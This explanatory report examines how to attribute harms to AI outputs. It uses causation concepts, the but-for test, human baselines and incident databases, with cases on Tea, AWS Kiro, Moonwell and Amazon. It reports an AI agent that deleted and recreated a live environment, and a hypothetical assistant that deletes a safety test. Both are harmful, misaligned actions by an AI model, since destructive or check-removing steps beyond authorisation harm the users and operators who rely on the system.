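# Attributing real-world incidents to AI outputs against a human baseline

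## What must be shown before an incident can be blamed on AI output?

Incident attribution means establishing what caused a harmful event. When an AI system was used in the work that went wrong, attribution means testing the claim that something the system produced, such as code or a chat reply, caused the harm or contributed to it. Engineers, courts, insurers, journalists and regulators all make such claims. An incident is a specific event in which harm, or near harm, occurred. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook of a public catalogue of such events, counts near harm only when something outside the system interrupted a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm. Attribution is difficult for software because AI models now write a great deal of it, records of who wrote what are patchy, and people wrote faulty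 code long before AI tools existed.

In an invented example, a small online shop wants its payment page to accept orders from abroad. A developer asks an AI coding assistant to make the change, the assistant writes forty lines of code, and the new page goes live on a Friday evening. Over the weekend, the page crashes for every customer whose address has no postcode, and the shop loses two days of foreign orders. On Monday, the owner tells the staff that AI broke the checkout.

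The owner has claimed that a model wrote those forty lines, that the lines contained the fault that crashed the page, and that the shop would probably have kept its orders if it had not used AI. The first claim is about provenance, the record of who or what produced the code and when. The second is about mechanism, and the third is counterfactual, about what would have happened without AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

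### How code reaches users

Evidence of where the code came from, if there is any, is mostly in the shop's code repository, which stores every version of its software. A developer saves a change there as a commit, which records an author, a time and a short message. To get commits into the version customers use, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them, which a colleague reads and either approves or sends back (code review). Automated tests usually run at the same point. Deployment then puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. The author field normally names the person who saved the change, so a developer who pastes in forty lines from an AI assistant is listed as their author unless somebody, or the tool itself, adds a note.

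Some flaws also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, which lists a software vulnerability in a public catalogue under its own identifier. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The number of CVEs doesn't measure the number of incidents, because many catalogued vulnerabilities never harm anyone and many harmful bugs never enter the catalogue. The shop's postcode bug, for example, would not get a CVE because it gives an attacker nothing to steal and affects only one business.

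### Provenance, mechanism and counterfactual come apart

Suppose the assistant did write the forty lines, but a line the developer typed by hand in the same commit caused the crash. The provenance claim is then true, but the mechanism claim is false. Logs can mislead in the same way. *AUDITA* (2026), a study of how to find causes when several automated agents act together, includes this problem in its test cases. A lockout stops a command before it takes effect, but an investigator who reads only the log cannot distinguish that command from the real cause.

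If the fault is instead in the assistant's lines, which assume that every address has a postcode, then AI output broke the checkout. But the shop's old page for domestic orders made the same assumption, and the developer had planned to copy it before deciding to try the assistant. The page would have crashed that same weekend anyway, so AI made no difference to whether the checkout broke.

If an AI assistant writes flawless page code but deletes an automated test that would have caught a mistake in the developer's own code, the page may crash. None of the assistant's code crashed it, but the page would have worked without the assistant. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall uses cases like this, where one event stops another from preventing a third, to argue that "cause" covers two relations: production, where one event brings about another, and dependence, where the later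 event would not have occurred without the earlier one. Mechanism corresponds roughly to production and the counterfactual claim to dependence, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI "really" caused an outage.

Of the three claims, engineers are best placed to check mechanism. They can remove the suspect lines, submit an address with no postcode, and see whether the page still crashes. Outsiders seldom have the access to do this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as the browser history or written reasoning of an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands). Investigators would often need that material to tell one explanation from another.

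### The but-for test

Lawyers have long used the but-for test to assess the counterfactual claim. They ask whether the harm would have come about as it did without the defendant's action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the usual legal view that a harm can't be attributed to an action if it would have happened anyway. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask a version of the same question before they admit a case.

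In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described the but-for test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". With AI, it is hard to choose what to change. Deleting the forty lines and running the page again shows only whether those lines mattered. Whether AI mattered depends on what the shop would have had without the assistant, which could be a different forty lines, a copy of the old page, or perhaps no foreign orders at all. Each alternative can give a different answer.

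Statisticians face the same problem with drugs. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a woman who took 80 milligrams of the cholesterol drug Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. Asking whether the drug caused her diabetes could mean asking whether she would have avoided it by taking 40 milligrams, or by taking the drug for only two years. Each question compares what happened with a different hypothetical case, and none of these cases can be observed. Dawid and Musio conclude that extra information can reduce this arbitrariness but cannot in general remove it. Anyone who claims that an incident would not have happened without AI should therefore say what they assume would have taken its place.

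#### Several causes, each of them necessary

The postcode fault would not have lost the orders on its own. A reviewer also approved the pull request without trying a foreign address, and the developer's account had permission to deploy on a Friday evening with no trial run. The shop would have kept its orders if any one of the fault, the careless review or the permission had been absent, so all three pass the but-for test.

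Accidents ordinarily have more than one cause, and the law allows for this. *“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both failures are but-for causes, and a but-for cause need not be the sole cause or even the main one. Ezell and colleagues also look for chains of causes in AI incidents, from training and design, through the tools and information around the system, to the system's own errors. They cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

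So "AI caused the outage" and "poor review caused the outage" can both be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The best-known formal measure of responsibility doesn't support dividing the blame into percentages either. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a degree of responsibility that depends on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter for the winner scores one sixth. At 6–5, each of the winner's votes decides the result, so each of those voters scores one. The shop's fault, review and permission resemble the 6–5 voters. Each scores one, so the scores are not shares of a total.

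#### A cause that took another's place

The developer's abandoned plan to copy the old page raises a different problem, which philosophers call pre-emption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins. Assassin A shoots the dictator; assassin B, also aiming, sees A pull the trigger and holds fire. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. Under a mechanical but-for test, A therefore did not cause the death. Courts in the English and American tradition reject that result and attach liability only to the cause that produced the harm, not to the one it pre-empted.

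The test also fails when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. In an essay also titled *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes two hunters who independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary for the death, so under the test neither caused it. One repair counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome, which makes both shots causes. But this definition may be too broad, since by the same reasoning someone who sells a gun to a killer who already has another one also causes the death.

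Automated investigators have the same weakness. *AUDITA* reports that methods which score one step at a time cannot represent two sufficient causes, because the outcome still occurs when either one is removed. Language models acting as judges solved the trivial control cases but made errors when causes were shared or there was no culprit. The paper's own method identified the exact set of causes in all 579 harmful cases from a generated set of 1,002 incidents, and named no culprit in 300 further cases that had none. These scores are impressive, but the researchers had specified the causal structure of the cases, which investigators of a real outage would have to work out.

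When the developer would have made the same mistake without the assistant, what to conclude about the assistant depends on the purpose. The team repairing the page needs to know which line broke it, not what the developer had planned to write. An owner deciding whether to ban coding assistants needs to know whether the page would have broken without the assistant (the but-for test). If it would have, the incident is not a reason for a ban.

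### One event and many events

Usually nobody can say what the developer would have done without the assistant. Perhaps one developer in ten would have forgotten about missing postcodes, or perhaps one in two. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar case, in which a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter and a dial changes the odds of an explosion. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause on Lewis's view, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. In the same way, an assistant that forgets postcodes more often than people do raises the odds of the error. To tell whether an assistant raises or lowers those odds, we need to know how often people forget.

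That rate, the human baseline, is how often people doing the same work without AI produce the same kind of harm. Its denominator is exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. If developers broke ten payment pages, the rate is 50% if they changed twenty pages but 0.05% if they changed twenty thousand.

A baseline makes it possible to test a claim about populations, such as "AI raises the rate of breaches," which is different from the claim that AI caused a particular breach. Courts make the same distinction in cases about medicines. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, explain that epidemiology addresses whether a substance can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular patient. Both questions mattered in the Lipitor litigation, in which more than three thousand women sued the manufacturer, Pfizer,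 over their diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, the court found no adequate proof that doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams could cause the disease. It was willing to consider whether 80 milligrams could, but found that the women in the two test cases had not shown that the drug caused their own illness.

A higher failure rate with AI does not establish that AI caused a particular failure. Suppose developers working by hand ship a thousand changes and ten break something, while comparable developers with an assistant ship a thousand similar changes and fifteen break something. The assistant has raised the failure rate by half. It may be that ten of the fifteen failures would have happened anyway and five are extra, and that share, five in fifteen, is called the excess fraction. But the totals would be the same if the assistant had prevented all ten human mistakes and introduced fifteen of its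 own. The chance that a failure picked at random from the fifteen would not have happened without AI is therefore anywhere between one third and one, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on a population leave some uncertainty about the individual case. Knowing how the harm came about can narrow the range, which is a good reason to investigate the mechanism as well as count failures.

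Proving that an AI output caused one incident does not show that the AI increases the overall number of incidents. An investigation might prove that an assistant's code crashed one payment page, yet the assistant might still prevent more crashes than it causes. In March 2021, some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 after a few recipients developed blood clots. Dawid and Musio recall that the rate of clots among recipients turned out to be lower than in the general population, and that attention then moved to one rare form of clot. The overall rate could not show whether the vaccine increased the risk of that form, because a baseline has to match the specific harm being investigated.

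### Causation, responsibility and liability

Showing that AI output caused a harm does not settle who must answer for it. Responsibility, in Gardner's sense, belongs to whoever must answer in law when something goes wrong. Liability is what may follow, such as a duty to pay compensation. People are sometimes legally responsible for harms they did not cause. For example, an employer answers for the wrongs of employees, and an owner may answer for an animal or a machine. An AI assistant is not a legal person, so it cannot be responsible in this sense. If its code loses the shop's orders, the candidates for responsibility are the developer, the shop and the company that sells the assistant.

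A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. Halpern imagines a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The treatment caused the death, but blame depends on what the doctor knew or should have known. Once the but-for test is met, courts also consider proximate cause, which is whether the contribution was of the right kind to justify liability. This is why Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that calling a system "implicated" in an incident does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law, or that anyone has proved a defect.

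Experiments show that people outside courtrooms judge cause partly by who chose the harmful act, not only by whether the harm would have happened anyway. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants short fictional stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, participants rated the AI's causal role at about 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. Yet in that second story, their ratings of how likely the loss would have been without the AI and without the user did not differ significantly. The stories laid out every agent's part, which real incidents rarely do, so an early news report that says an assistant "decided" to change a payment page may be enough to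 move readers towards blaming AI before anyone has checked the code.

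## Did AI cause these four incidents?

Between July 2025 and March 2026, people publicly blamed AI for a leak of private photographs and messages, an outage in Amazon's cloud business, a pricing error at a cryptocurrency lender and a run of failures in Amazon's online shop. Each time, someone denied that AI was to blame. The two sides often argued about different claims. Critics pointed out that an AI tool had played some part in the work, and others replied that people make the same mistakes. Both statements can be true, so each case needs separate verdicts on provenance, mechanism and counterfactual.

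### The Tea leak, July 2025

Tea is an app on which women share notes about men they date. In July 2025 it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. That same week, according to the Associated Press's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women* (2025), the company confirmed a breach that exposed users' selfies and identity documents. Users of the message board 4chan had found a storage bucket (a folder of files on Google's Firebase cloud service) that anyone could open. Tea counted about 72,000 images in it, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photos that women had sent in to verify their accounts.

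Many commentators blamed the leak on vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI model what you want and accepting its code with little checking. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) covered the accusation and the negligence claims that followed. The accusation seems to have rested mainly on how elementary the mistake was. The programmer Simon Willison rejected it in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*. Tea had said that the bucket held data from before 24 February 2024, which the company had failed to move when it adopted a more secure system. Willison reasoned that the code was just as old, and that nobody could have vibe-coded such an app then.

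This argument holds up well for the images. It doesn't rule out that an AI assistant wrote a few lines of the code, because GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had been on general sale since 2022. But that possibility applies to almost any code from those years, and it isn't evidence that an assistant wrote this code.

The defence that the system was old does not cover the second exposure. A few days after the first, 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reported that a security researcher, Kasra Rahjerdi, had reached a separate database of more than a million private messages, some of them only a week old. According to a passage quoted on Slashdot, any user could open it with their own API key, the credential the app uses to request data. Tea told the press that outsiders had read the messages "as part of the initial incident",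 according to Engadget's *Data breach at Tea reportedly contains images and DMs from last week*. Whether or not it was one incident, Tea was still using this database in July 2025, when vibe coding was common, and somebody could have written or changed its access rules at any time up to then.

That leaves the question open, because the messages also go back to the beginning of 2023, according to NDTV. This suggests that the database, and perhaps its faulty access rule, predates vibe coding. But companies usually copy old messages across when they move to a new system, and Tea said that it had migrated to a new system as it grew. The age of the messages therefore can't show when the rule was written, though the change history of the database's settings could.

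How the data leaked is clearer. In TheServerSide, programmer David Aldridge traces both leaks to the same beginner's mistake of letting the app on a user's phone reach the stored data directly. A safer design puts a server in between to check who is asking for what. Aldridge thinks an inexperienced programmer is much more likely than AI to have made the mistake. The first leak gives his view some support, since a team that left one data store open before vibe coding existed could easily have left another open without AI. But one earlier mistake by the same company is a very small baseline, so it shows only that the second leak could plausibly have happened without AI, not that it would have.

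### The AWS outage, December 2025

The evidence of AI involvement is much more direct for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS makes and sells, change a live system (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026). The agent reportedly determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

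Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the presence of an AI tool was a coincidence. In a public rebuttal, Amazon added that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action.

Amazon disputed several details of the newspaper's report. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Since Amazon corrected the location of the second event, it probably would have corrected this central allegation too if it were false. So Kiro probably did delete the environment, although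 the only direct evidence comes from anonymous insiders.

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is true, but it does not answer the but-for question. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error and didn't. Amazon's claim would be true whether one in a hundred engineers, given the same problem and permissions, would have deleted the environment by hand or ninety in a hundred would have. At the first rate, the outage would have been very unlikely without Kiro, while at the second, Kiro would have made hardly any difference. To tell which is closer to the truth, an investigator would need to know what the problem was and how engineers normally repair it, since deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes a sensible repair.

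The permissions were also a cause. With a narrower role, the deletion would presumably have failed. Requiring a second person's approval might also have prevented it. AWS normally requires this, but the Financial Times reports that the engineers did not need it. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". This is a good criticism of AWS's controls, but the agent was still a cause, just as the faulty line of code at the online shop was still a cause despite the careless review. By "user error", Amazon seems to mean that a person should have prevented the outage, which is a claim about responsibility.

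The word "coincidence" is easier to defend. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times. When use is that common, investigators will find AI in the background of many outages even if it causes none of them, so a tool's presence alone proves little. But if the agent itself deleted the environment, it was directly involved.

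The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is a claim about a baseline, and it bears on whether AWS should keep using Kiro. But Amazon gave no failure rates for changes made with and without AI, and even those rates could not show what caused the December outage.

### The Moonwell pricing error, February 2026

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending service run by software on public blockchains. Customers deposit one token as collateral and borrow others against it. If the collateral falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral, which is called liquidation. Loans and liquidations therefore depend on the price oracle, the component that supplies each token's value.

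One of the tokens, cbETH, represents ether (ETH) that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Each cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, and to price it in dollars the software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether:

cbETH price in dollars = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH)

The new oracle left out the second factor. On 15 February 2026 it began reporting a price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200. Automated traders repaid tiny amounts of debt and took whole tokens in return. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous post-mortem, reports that the risk manager capped new borrowing within four minutes. Liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. The lender was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, or loans that the remaining collateral could not cover. Borrowers also lost collateral, and MEXC's *Moonwell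 Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident* (2026) puts the net loss of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million.

Unlike Tea's code, Moonwell's was public, so critics had something specific to point to. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that one of Moonwell's core contributors introduced the error in pull request 578. A commit message in that pull request listed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a co-author. The security auditor Pashov publicised the co-author credit, and within hours people were calling the incident a failure of vibe coding.

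The trailer is good evidence that Claude contributed to the commit, but it does not show who left out the multiplication. Rekt lists Claude's contributions: fixing the validation of a number, adding code to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, removing an unused import, and adding a check that the reported price was greater than zero. None of these is the price calculation, so the list does not support Rekt's conclusion that the AI made the error. Claude may have written the faulty configuration, or a person may have written it before Claude edited the file. The history of that line would be better evidence of who wrote it than the trailer.

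The zero check would have accepted $1.12, because $1.12 is more than zero. No test compared the price with the market, and Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy argued that an automated test suite should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Ohtamaa also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. His question presupposed an error, so the exercise can't show whether an ordinary AI review would have noticed it. GitHub's Copilot had reviewed all four changed files before the merge and made four comments, but it missed the fault. Human reviewers also missed it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders approved the change.

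Pashov later softened the charge. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor conceded even senior developers could have made the mistake, but still criticised the lack of rigorous testing. The concession has the same limit as Amazon's defence, since what a senior developer could do is weak evidence of what this one would have done without AI. But it is a fair reason not to treat the error itself as proof that AI wrote the code.

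AI could have contributed less directly. Protos notes that observers pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than a thousand commits in the previous week. If AI tools made that pace possible, the contributor may have had less time to check each change, even if a person typed the faulty configuration. In Hall's terms, this would be dependence without production. Testing it would require comparing how carefully the contributor worked before and after adopting the tools.

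#### The earlier failures

Moonwell had two pricing failures in the previous four months. At first, these look like a human baseline, which would suggest that the lender made such errors without AI.

On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, the price feeds for three tokens fell below the prices on exchanges. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* describes how an attacker repeatedly borrowed the underpriced tokens and sold them for more elsewhere. This left the lender, Moonwell, with $1.7 million of bad debt. On 4 November, a feed from the outside supplier Chainlink priced one unit of another token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The attacker made about $1 million and left Moonwell with $3.7 million of bad debt, a figure Behnke (2025) also gives in *Explained*.

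None of these accounts mentions AI. That is weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, since the writers were explaining the attacks and had no particular reason to ask who wrote Moonwell's code. Moonwell's developers were certainly using AI tools at some stage, because a change in its repository adds instructions for an AI coding agent and a file of standing instructions for Claude. The same change replaces the wrsETH feed, so it was probably made after the November failure, and the files can't be used to show that AI played any part in either earlier incident.

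The earlier failures would make a poor baseline even if people had written every line. In both, the bad prices came from data feeds, whereas in February Moonwell's own configuration left out a step. Rekt treats the November failure as another missing multiplication by the dollar price of ether, but leaving out that step would make a price far too low, and the wrsETH price was far too high. In both November and February, Moonwell's software acted on an absurd price, which points to a weakness in its safeguards that predates the Claude trailer. That weakness doesn't show whether a developer working alone would have forgotten the multiplication.

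### Amazon's shop, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay, check their accounts or see prices. The outage was one of four severe incidents in a week. Amazon's retail engineers met on 10 March to discuss them. The briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had deleted the Gen-AI reference before the meeting.

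Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. The note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covered outages from a single week. A "Gen-AI assisted change" can also be a change an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. So the note could be accurate about the longer trend even if Amazon is right about the four incidents. The note didn't list the incidents the meeting would discuss, so outsiders can't check its claim case by case.

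Somebody may have deleted the phrase because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, so we can infer little from the deletion. The first version is evidence that at least one person preparing the meeting thought AI was a factor, and that person was better placed to know than most outsiders. But this is much weaker evidence than a completed investigation of each outage.

In the one incident that involved an AI tool, the tool's wrong advice was part of the cause. By Amazon's own account, an engineer made an error by following that advice. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI because its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, but those weak limits on the damage were only another part of the cause.

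Amazon could make a better argument from the wiki. Without the tool, the engineer might have opened the same outdated page and followed the same bad advice, in which case AI made no difference. Or the engineer might have noticed the date on the page or asked a colleague. It would help to know whether the wiki stated the bad advice explicitly or the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it. Amazon's word "inferred" could mean either.

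The longer trend could be due to job cuts rather than AI. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts, which Amazon disputes. When a company adopts AI tools and loses thousands of staff in the same months, it can't tell which change made its website less reliable just by counting incidents before and after.

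### How the OECD monitor recorded Moonwell and Amazon

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. AI writes the monitor's summaries and the reasons for each classification, and the OECD warns readers not to report the entries as its official view. The entries on Moonwell and Amazon's shop are both more definite than the evidence supports.

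The title of the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* states that AI generated the faulty code and that the error caused the loss. The reasons given under the title support only some AI involvement. According to them, a human developer could have made the flaw, but the label "AI incident" is justified because AI-assisted coding "played a role". Moonwell's own post-mortem, as quoted by Protos, gives the cause as a misconfigured oracle that used the raw exchange rate.

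The Amazon entry departs further from the parties' accounts. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes multiple severe outages in both the shop and AWS to AI-assisted changes, and blames "inadequate review of AI-generated code". Amazon denies that any of the March incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Even the internal note, the strongest evidence against the company, named AI-assisted changes as one factor among others. The mention of AWS may come from press coverage, since the Financial Times article on the March meeting also recounted the Kiro outage in December. The entry is dated 10 March, the day of the meeting, and contains none of Amazon's denials.

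### The verdicts

The table separates Tea's two exposures because the evidence for them differs.

| Incident | Provenance: did AI produce the code, action or advice? | Mechanism: did that output bring about the harm? | Counterfactual: would the harm have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, images | No evidence that it did; the system predates vibe coding | No known link to AI; the bucket was open to anyone | Almost certainly |
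| Tea, messages | Unknown | No known link to AI; any user's key opened the database | Plausible, since the company had left another store open |
| AWS, December 2025 | Probably, according to four insiders; Amazon has not denied it | Probably, together with excessive permissions | Unknown |
| Moonwell | AI helped with the pull request; the author of the faulty part is unknown | Not shown; Claude's listed edits do not include the price calculation | Unknown |
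| Amazon's shop | AI gave bad advice in one incident; Amazon denies any AI-written code | Yes in that incident, together with weak safeguards; not shown in the others | Unknown for that incident; not shown to depend on AI in the others |

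## What can incident databases tell us about harm from AI?

The OECD's entries on Moonwell and Amazon are among thousands of records used as evidence that harm from AI is rising. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. These totals depend heavily on what journalists cover and how much people use AI, so a rising total doesn't by itself show that AI has become more harmful.

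### How a news story becomes a record

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 and modeled it on aviation's shared accident records, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to one already listed.

Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors must be able to identify a specific event, an AI system and a harm or near harm, and at least one source must support the account. The AI need only be implicated, meaning it played an important part in the chain of events. Editors apply the but-for test to published reports, and they record allegations without ruling on every factual claim.

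Suppose a newspaper had covered the online shop's crashed payment page. A database editor would read that an AI assistant wrote the faulty lines and would probably decide that the case passed the test. The editor would be asking the right question but would lack the fact needed to answer it, because the news story would be very unlikely to mention that the developer had earlier planned to copy the old page, which had the same fault.

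Annotators for the AI Incident Database can use a form from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to record whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators had applied this scheme to 214 of more than 750 incidents by 2024. A clear link is evidence of how the AI led to the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the outcome would have happened without the AI.

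The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label, so a mistake repeated by ten outlets would override one accurate report. The OECD's definition covers harm to which AI "directly or indirectly" leads, but includes no test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say.

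The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has some odd entries. In late September 2026, it listed a fault in the autopilot of the Boeing 737 MAX, on the reasoning that software which makes real-time decisions about an aircraft is AI. Within two days, it also gained at least four entries on overlapping stories about misbehaving OpenAI agents. Because entries can overlap, and some describe hazards such as a US congressman's call for a treaty on self-improving AI, the total of about 17,930 is not a count of separate harms.

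The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each incident in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, severity and cause. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), by the tool's developer, explains that "cause" covers only whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether anyone intended the harm, and whether it came before or after the system's release. MIT reports that about half of all incidents are tagged "intentional". Many of these are scams, and the tag doesn't show whether the scammer would have cheated the same people without AI.

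MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the labels on ten incidents. Two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm, and their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed at least that well with the consensus the reviewers later reached, but 0.31 is a low standard to meet. The reviewers also had to use only the reports, so the test measured whether people and models read a report the same way, not whether the report was true.

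More careful editing could fix some of these problems. Drawing on seven years of incident reporting, Paeth and colleagues argue that it could never remove uncertainty about cause, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Mandatory reporting would not remove it either, since even the company that runs a system may have kept no useful logs. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty, as one labelling scheme does by marking technical causes as "known" or "potential", but a simple count of incidents loses this information.

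### Six filters between a harm and the count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that a harm must pass to be counted in an incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

A harm can go undetected when it develops slowly or is spread thinly across many people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, so the pattern may never be noticed.

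Attribution requires somebody to recognise that AI was involved. Incidents caused by faulty code are probably lost at this step more than at any other, because a crash caused by a model's code looks like any other crash. A chatbot that insults a customer is much easier to recognise. People can also blame AI for a harm it had nothing to do with, as they seem to have done with Tea's leaked images, and then an incident that doesn't belong gets through.

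Next, somebody has to write down what happened and keep the record. Companies are best placed to do this, but McGregor points out that their opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain any written account of harm, which gives companies a reason not to write one. This filter mostly removes failures that only insiders saw.

Even a good record of an incident is useful to the public only if it reaches someone willing to disclose it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Such filings exist to inform investors, so the figure doesn't prove concealment, and a company may have disclosed an incident elsewhere. But the low figure is consistent with the databases getting most of their material from the press. The public knows about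 Amazon's internal note on "Gen-AI assisted changes" only because the Financial Times saw it.

Whether a database records an incident depends on who happens to be reading the news. By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them send in articles they come across, according to Mengesha and colleagues. These contributors can easily miss harms that only local or non-English outlets report.

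Each incident database sets its own scope, so totals from different databases aren't comparable. Atherton and McGregor, for example, sensibly tell editors to leave out a leak of data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls were at fault, and a chatbot outage with no serious consequences.

If each of the six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, one in 64 harms would reach the database. If journalists then took more interest, and the disclosure filter let through three quarters instead of half, the count would rise by 50%, as much as the AI Incident Database grew in a year, with no change in the amount of harm.

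### More harm, more use or more reporting

A count of incidents combines three quantities:

incidents counted = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The number of incidents in a database depends on how often AI is used, how many harms occur per use, and what share of those harms is reported. Doubling any one of these doubles the count, but only harms per use shows whether AI has become more dangerous. In most areas, nobody knows the number of uses, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that this is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driving is the main exception, because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven.

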